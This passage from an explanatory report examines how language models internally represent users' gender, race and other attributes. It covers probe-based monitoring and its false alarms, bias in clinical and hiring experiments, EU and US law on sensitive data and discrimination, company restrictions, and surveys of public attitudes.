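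That belief can be hard to measure. When Choi and colleagues asked the chatbot for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. They found only two requests that were not heavily skewed, and none that worked for a larger model or for attributes other than gender. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes dashboard-style probes on a smaller Llama model that gave a 94% probability of "male" for a neutral question. Adding the phrase "as a mum of three" only lowered this to about 50%. An overseer who doesn't know the probe's reading for neutral text could easily mistake that default for evidence about the user.

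The post describes an experiment on 520 pairs of messages, made by editing 48 everyday messages one feature at a time. Adding a single emoji changed the model's estimate of the user's gender from male to female in 15% of the relevant messages. In one example, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence, and adding the emoji also made the answer focus more on anxiety. Steering the estimate back towards male, with the emoji still in place, removed that emphasis. This is only one example, but it shows how an overseer can trace a cue's effect on the estimate and then on the answer.

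### Race features in clinical notes

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) looked for representations of race in two small Gemma-2 models processing hospital discharge summaries. Patients had reported their own race, but only 4.3% of the notes mentioned it. The researchers took each sparse autoencoder feature's highest value in a note, trained a probe on these values to separate Black from White patients, and kept the feature with the largest weight. That feature alone achieved an AUC of 0.63 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.72 in the 9-billion-parameter model, too low to identify an individual patient's race reliably.

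The feature responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). It also responded to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Finding this out required reading clinical text, because a public catalogue's descriptions of features could be misleading. The catalogue said one feature was about vehicle maintenance, but in the notes that feature responded to heart valve replacements.

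To test whether the feature affected answers, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. As in the hiring experiments, the written reasoning never mentioned race.

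This is good evidence that the feature matters, but it may exaggerate the effect of race. The feature also responds to signs of violence, so strengthening it may have introduced the idea of violence directly. The researchers also chose how much to strengthen it based partly on how many "yes" answers that produced.

Switching the feature off worked well when the models invented patients. Without either intervention, 88% of the smaller model's invented cocaine abuse cases involved Black patients. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching the feature off reduced it to 46%.

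The results were much worse when the models assessed real notes or detailed pain cases. Ahsan and Wallace wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical cases and found a statistically significant difference in the models' scores on all five tests. They then ablated seven race features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%, and the racial gap shrank slightly in only two of the five tests. A monitor that relied on these features would have missed most of the bias revealed by changing the stated race.

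Their explanation is that information about race may be more spread out in complex cases and mixed with medical concepts. Hu, Li and Gao found something similar for proxies. Reversing neurons linked to explicit racial labels removed the models' most common error, but reversing those linked to languages and countries left some of it. In Llama, the language and country neurons were more active for Asian identity but had less influence on the answer. The activity shown on a monitoring dashboard is therefore a poor measure of influence.

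This undercuts Ahsan's hope, expressed in Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, that a race feature would "light up" to alert a doctor when race was informing the output. Gender may be easier to monitor. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that three open models stored gender information in a small number of places, where researchers could reliably change it.

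### Finding identities with few labels

A monitor also has to work on text unlike its training examples. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer tested this in *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*. They studied "identity concepts", their term for patterns that respond when a text mentions a protected group or when its style hints at the author's identity. They compared a linear probe with a concept bottleneck, a network with a layer in which some entries must match named groups. The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a method finds most examples of a group and is usually right when it flags one.

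| Test data | Probe, same dataset | Probe, other datasets | Bottleneck, same dataset | Bottleneck, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Online comments | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

Both methods detected gender in biographies almost perfectly when trained on biographies, but failed when trained on other data. A probe trained on mentions of race scored 0.08 at detecting African American English, which is unsurprising because writing in a dialect is different from mentioning race.

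The researchers also tried a method that needs no labelled texts. For each group, it averages the embeddings of a few words and subtracts the average for all the groups. This worked better for marginalised groups than for majorities, whereas the trained methods worked better for whichever groups were common in their data. None of the three methods was good enough to use without improvement.

Schröder and colleagues (2026) asked whether more flexible probes would help. They scored probes by precision, the share of positive readings that are correct, averaged over possible thresholds. Linear probes scored close to 1.00 on biographies and on hand-written stereotypes about LGBTQ people, but only 0.08 to 0.31 on two datasets of real hate speech. The labels may explain part of that drop. Annotators of the hate speech datasets marked only the groups under attack, so a probe that detected a harmless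 mention of Muslims would be counted as wrong.

Small neural networks were usually no better than linear probes. The clearest exception was when they were trained on the largest comment dataset, which gave them an advantage that carried over to other data. A company with few labels should probably start with a linear probe.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to reduce the need for labels. The system learns from ordinary web text to compress the activations at each token into 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder then answers questions using only those concepts, which an auditor can inspect. After fine-tuning on 78 user attributes, the decoder could also answer questions about gender and age, which the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning. It did about as well as a decoder that read the full activations. These tests used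 artificial prompts in which a background note revealed the user's gender or age, so they don't show that the method would work on subtle cues.

### Rare attributes and false alarms

Even a very accurate probe gives mostly false alarms when few people have the attribute. Suppose 2% of users have it, and the probe correctly classifies 95% of them and 95% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it correctly flags 190 of the 200 who have the attribute and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 who don't. The chance that a positive reading is correct is:

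$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{190}{680} \approx 28\%$$

For nine in ten positive readings to be correct, the probe would have to correctly classify about 99.8% of people without the attribute. Requiring a positive reading from a second, equally accurate probe as well would raise the share of correct positives to 88% if the two probes' errors were independent, but probes reading the same activations will tend to make the same mistakes.

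Totals are easier to correct than individual readings. The probe flags 6.8% of users, and an auditor who knows its error rates can calculate the true share, $(0.068 - 0.05)/(0.95 - 0.05) = 2\%$. False alarms also make unequal treatment look smaller than it is. If the model approves 40% of people with the attribute and 60% of others, the approval rate will be about 54% among flagged users and 60% among the rest, so the true gap of 20 points will appear to be less than 6.

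The auditor can correct this too, if the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the model's decisions. They are related if the model penalises everyone it represents as having the attribute, including people who don't have it. In that case, the gap between flagged and unflagged users is itself a useful measure of discrimination.

### The privacy cost

A guess held in activations normally disappears once the model has finished its answer. A monitor turns it into a labelled number, which a company can store, sell or lose in a data breach. Companies already keep detailed profiles of users. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) reproduces one that ChatGPT had accumulated, which included the user's average message length and the percentage of recent messages with "bad interaction quality". Inferred ethnicity or sexuality would be far more damaging in such a profile.

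In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to a model's guesses about them. They built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, and the users rated 215 of these inferences. The tool read conversations rather than activations, but its output resembles what a monitor might show.

Most participants were more curious than upset, and average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 found at least one inference uncomfortable. They disliked some inferences for being wrong, but also disliked some because they were accurate. One participant felt that an accurate inference from legal records about gender identity was a violation, given the political climate. The participants were regular users who had agreed to let a tool analyse their chat history, so other people might be less comfortable.

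Participants' comfort depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the user's behalf. Some wanted to correct mistakes, while others accepted that an inference existed but wanted to limit who could use it. The dashboard fits these wishes fairly well because it shows users the guess about them and lets them change it. On a shared family computer, though, the dashboard could reveal a teenager's sexuality to their parents.

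An employer can reduce the risk by taking readings on its own computers, deleting each one after the test and keeping only totals. But if the employer deletes a reading, the applicant can't later use it to challenge a rejection. Totals can also expose individuals in small groups, for instance when only one person applied that day. A recruiter who receives only applications where race affected the result can guess what the monitor found, but adding some randomly chosen applications would make that guess less reliable. These precautions don't settle whether the law permits the processing.

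Monitoring can also entrench crude categories. The dashboard team originally included a non-binary category but dropped it after finding, among other problems, that the artificial conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. The resulting probe places all users on a scale from male to female, even those who are neither.

### Testing the outputs instead

Counterfactual testing avoids many of these problems. A tester can swap Morehouse for Emory in an invented application and compare the model's outputs, which requires no access to activations and no inferences about real people. This can detect the effect of information even when it is spread widely through the model. In the clinical experiments, counterfactual testing revealed bias that ablating the race features barely reduced.

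Its main weakness is that auditors can test only the changes they think of, and few would have thought to add an emoji. Some attributes are also hard to change in isolation, since rewriting an essay in another dialect may change its meaning or quality. The choice of test matters too. Sun and colleagues, for example, found a gap between the results of explicit and implicit prompts.

A probe can help fill that gap. An auditor could make thousands of small edits to invented texts, use the probe to see which ones change the model's estimate of ethnicity or gender, and then test whether those edits also change its decisions. Because the texts are invented, nobody would have to monitor real applicants.

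## Laws, company decisions and surveys of the public

Neither European Union nor United States law expressly regulates what a model may represent internally. EU data protection law regulates information about people, including guesses about them, while US discrimination law mostly regulates decisions. Both affect whether engineers erase an attribute or monitor it, because they usually need to know some people's ethnicity or sexuality to fit an eraser or check a probe.

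### Sensitive data in the European Union

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process "special categories" of personal data unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. They also include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health data, and data about sex life or sexual orientation. Employers can't easily rely on consent, because job applicants may not feel free to refuse.

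In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 covers data from which someone could deduce a listed trait (case C-184/20). The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their interests. The authorities published the declarations online, including the names of partners. A name is not on the Article 9 list, but a man who names a male partner has probably revealed his sexual orientation.

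In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company wanted it. So a recruiter that stores a model's guess about an applicant's race probably can't avoid Article 9 by pointing out that the guess may be wrong. The Court has not settled how weak a clue can be and still fall under the ban. Many surnames suggest an ethnicity, so a very broad reading would make almost every résumé special category data.

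### Is a representation personal data?

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, raise a different problem from the activations it computes for one applicant.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion that addressed whether model weights can contain personal data. Varytimidou explains in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* that the Board rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, and told regulators to judge each case. A model can count as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant. Hamburg's regulator had argued earlier that year that language models do not store personal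 data at all. On either view, a general direction for race is probably not personal data, because it describes no one in particular.

Activations computed from a named applicant's résumé relate to that applicant, as does an embedding that a recruitment site keeps in the applicant's file, so both are likely to be personal data. It is an open question whether they also fall under Article 9 when a probe could read race from them. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the Board left special category data and profiling out of its opinion.

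A probe's output is a clearer case because it explicitly records someone's supposed ethnicity. This gives companies a reason to avoid measuring race even to prevent discrimination, since doing so may expose them to more legal risk than not measuring it.

A proposed amendment to the GDPR would address sensitive data inside models more directly. Under the European Commission's original text of November 2025, developers would have to take steps to avoid collecting such data, and to remove any they found in a training set or a model. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to stop the data from affecting outputs or reaching other people. The proposal concerns data about individual people, so it probably wouldn't require developers to erase a model's general concept of ethnicity.

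The amendment is not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that it would open up personal data for AI training. In November, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) described a European Trade Union Institute study arguing that the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data rights. Michael McGrath, the EU justice commissioner, denied that simplifying the rules means weakening protections (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026).

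### Faces and bias correction under the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, sexual orientation, sex life, trade union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

The definitions limit this ban considerably. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, in which biometric data, such as facial images, come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A categorisation system is one whose purpose is to assign people to categories. The ban would cover an app that claims to detect gay people from photographs, but not a language model that infers race from "Morehouse", because the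 name of a college is not biometric data. A chest X-ray classifier that encodes race as a by-product probably falls outside the ban too, since its purpose is diagnosis. But an employer that read race from every applicant's video interview might break the ban even if it only wanted to check for discrimination.

The Act also permits some processing of sensitive data to correct bias. Article 10(5) originally gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems, a class that includes most hiring tools. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that paragraph and inserted a new Article 4a. The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It creates no new duty to look for bias, and it applies only where the processing is strictly necessary,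 a standard that the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep, according to the National Law Review. The main conditions are:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use, applies strong security and controls who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
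- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

These conditions favour counterfactual tests with invented résumés, because an employer could use real applicants' ethnicity only if such tests were not enough. In that case, the employer could use ethnicity labels to fit an eraser or validate a probe, but apparently couldn't give them to an outside auditor. The permission also ends when the bias is corrected, so it fits poorly with a permanent monitor that reads every applicant's ethnicity.

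Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same regulation postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

### Discrimination law in the United States

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race. Disparate impact means using a practice that applies equally to everyone but disadvantages a protected group and isn't necessary for the job. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company that required high school diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones.

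Rejecting Morehouse graduates because they are probably Black would be disparate treatment. If a model penalised career gaps without good reason and this mostly affected women, those women could claim disparate impact. Ignoring traits such as race and sex therefore protects an employer better against claims of disparate treatment than against claims of disparate impact.

Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, and the same act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. The separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues found most accurate would therefore probably be illegal in hiring. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used looks legally safer, because it applies one formula to every applicant and doesn't require anyone's race when the model runs. It resembles hiding applicants' names more than adding points to their scores,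 though a court could disagree.

In 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that members of majority groups face the same standard of proof as everyone else in discrimination cases. That standard would therefore apply to white and male applicants, whom the models in those hiring experiments tended to reject more often.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the law against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own lawsuits. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in California allowed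 job seekers over 40 to pursue a collective claim that Workday's screening software discriminated by age.

States can also go further. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.

Another order, from July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes three practices as problems, which are suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating how outputs represent either, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias. The order doesn't mention internal representations, but erasing race from a general-purpose model might make it harder for a developer to meet the requirement for accurate facts about race.

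### Body size

Michigan has banned weight discrimination since the 1970s. New York City has banned it in employment, housing and public accommodations since November 2023, and a few other cities have similar rules. Washington State's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that obesity always counts as an impairment under the state's disability law. Federal disability law is narrower, because most appeals courts that have considered the question count obesity as an impairment only if it has an underlying physiological disorder.

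In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder who believed he had lost his job because of his weight. It found that EU law has no general ban on obesity discrimination, but that obesity can count as a disability if it hinders someone's working life over the long term.

| Rule | Ethnicity | Sexual orientation | Gender | Body size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
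| GDPR special category | Yes | Yes | Not in itself | Only if it reveals health |
| AI Act ban on biometric inference | Yes, as race | Yes | No | No |
| US federal employment law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely, as a disability |

In most of the United States, an employer could therefore openly instruct a model to prefer thin applicants. Rejected applicants could sue only on the basis of a protected trait, for instance if the preference disadvantaged more women than men. An audit designed around legal duties would probably omit weight, even though Kolli and colleagues found that vision models judged people by body type about as often as by age. The weaker privacy protection makes it easier to collect the labels a test would need, but without a legal duty few companies have a reason to collect them.

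### What companies have restricted

In February 2020 Google's image-labelling service for developers began returning "person" instead of labels such as "man" and "woman". Google told customers that nobody can infer gender from appearance and that the labels could reinforce unfair bias. It announced a change only to the labels, so the underlying network may have continued to encode perceived gender.

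Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its facial analysis service would stop offering tools that infer gender, age, emotion and several other characteristics. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had until June 2023. But Microsoft kept the capabilities for controlled accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. It had therefore limited who could obtain the predictions without erasing the attributes.

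OpenAI trained the voice version of GPT-4o, released in 2024, to withhold some guesses about speakers. The model was supposed to refuse requests to infer traits that a voice can't establish, such as intelligence or religious beliefs, and to answer cautiously about traits that a voice might establish, such as an accent. In OpenAI's tests, the share of appropriate responses rose from 60% for an early version to 84% for the released one. The tests measured only the model's answers, not what its activations represented about the speaker.

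In January 2026 OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT to give users who are probably minors a more restricted service. The prediction is based on signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and when the person is usually active. If the user's age remains uncertain, the restrictions apply. OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed whether the chatbot's activations contribute to the prediction. The company chose to infer age and act on it because ignoring age could endanger children. Adults wrongly classified as minors can restore full access, but they have to reveal more about themselves by submitting a selfie or identity document.

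As far as the companies disclosed, none of these decisions limited what a model encodes. Google, Microsoft and the GPT-4o team restricted outputs, while age prediction used an inferred attribute in a new way. Restrictions on outputs are easier to explain to customers and to reverse than limits on what a model encodes. Microsoft would have had difficulty making its exception for blind users if it had erased the information from its model.

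### What people accept

*What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 3,745 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The researchers chose this group partly because its members label many of the datasets used to train vision models. Half the workers read about software that analysed faces to choose advertisements, and half about software that analysed faces to help choose job candidates. The workers then rated eight inferences from 1 (strongly agree that the inference is acceptable) to 7 (strongly disagree).

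On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher scores mean stronger objection, inferring skin colour averaged 2.88 for advertising and 4.19 for hiring. Gender showed a similar pattern. The hiring average for skin colour is close to neutral, so it indicates division or uncertainty more than firm rejection. Respondents objected to inferring likability in both settings, with averages of 5.04 for advertising and 5.16 for hiring. Asking whether an inference was "fair", "reasonable" or one of four similar words made no significant difference, which suggests that the opinions did not depend on the phrasing.

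When respondents rejected inferences about character, roughly three quarters of their explanations were that AI cannot tell such things from a face. When they rejected inferences about visible features in hiring, 51% of the explanations were that the feature was irrelevant to the job and 21% that using it would cause harm. Better accuracy might therefore change some people's minds about inferring likability, but would do little to make inferring skin colour acceptable in hiring.

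These views vary between countries. For *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI* (2024), Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues surveyed 4,468 people, split roughly evenly between Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States. Respondents everywhere tended to oppose inferring intelligence and trustworthiness from faces, but disagreed strongly about inferring skin colour and beauty. Japanese respondents were the most critical and Kenyans the most favourable. Age may explain some of this gap, since 52% of Kenyan respondents were under 35, compared with 21% of Japanese respondents. In all four countries, people were more negative about using facial analysis in hiring than in advertising.

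*AI-competent individuals and laypeople tend to oppose facial analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2022) found that people's competence in AI did not affect how they rated facial analysis AI, although people with different levels of competence gave somewhat different reasons.

None of the three surveys covered a model that encodes an attribute but never reveals or uses it. The two larger ones also left out sexual orientation and body size. Monteiro and colleagues came closer to the first case by interviewing ChatGPT users, who judged inferences that the chatbot had never stated. Some wanted to prevent certain inferences from being made at all, which is the closest position to removal. However, even participants with strong privacy concerns were generally comfortable with the AI company making inferences.

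### Recognition without exposure

General surveys can hide the views of the people most affected. Oliver Haimson and colleagues surveyed 742 Americans, with extra participants from minority groups, and found that non-binary, transgender and disabled people had more negative attitudes to AI than others. In a 2018 study by Foad Hamidi and colleagues, 13 transgender people were overwhelmingly negative about software that infers gender, and doubted that it could recognise something so personal.

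*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) describes interviews in which trans and non-binary users of voice assistants were uncomfortable with the idea of being visible to AI developers. A company's promise to detect their gender more accurately, or to monitor how its model uses that information, would not necessarily reassure them.

Other complaints are about a lack of recognition. *Queering the Audits* (2026) argues that systems trained on too little queer experience assume that users are heterosexual and cisgender, and that standard tests miss harms that affected communities notice. Removing such a system's representation of sexual orientation could leave that assumption in place. A man who asks for advice about his husband needs the model to understand the relationship he has mentioned, but he may not want it to infer his sexuality from a question about holiday destinations.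 *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice, cites earlier evidence of both filtering and stereotyped portrayals. Keeping everything a model has learned is therefore not a solution either.

Disabled people can have an additional reason to want software to recognise these attributes. A blind person who relies on image descriptions may want to know the apparent race or gender of people in a photograph, which a sighted viewer could see, but the people pictured may not want software to guess. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) examines this conflict and notes that Facebook's own research acknowledged some of the tensions. Bennett, Bigham and colleagues (2021) interviewed screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and so had a stake on both sides. Where possible, using the pictured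 person's own description of themselves avoids the conflict, because it provides the information without a guess.

Evidence from fat people is much scarcer. Payne, Taylor and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 fat people about online communities in *Building Solidarity Amid Hostility*. Participants used these communities to develop a shared identity and to understand "the problem of being fat" as a fault in how society is designed, not in their bodies. A moderation system might miss abuse directed at such a community if it couldn't recognise fatness, and could suppress the community's own conversations if it treated every mention of fatness as an insult or a health problem.

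A 2020 dispute at Instagram shows why AI models may have to recognise details of bodies as well as words. Instagram repeatedly removed photographs of Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black plus-size model, covering her breasts with her arms. After a campaign, it changed its nudity rules to allow photographs of people holding or cupping their breasts. Moderators applying the new rule have to distinguish that pose from a sexual one on bodies of different sizes.
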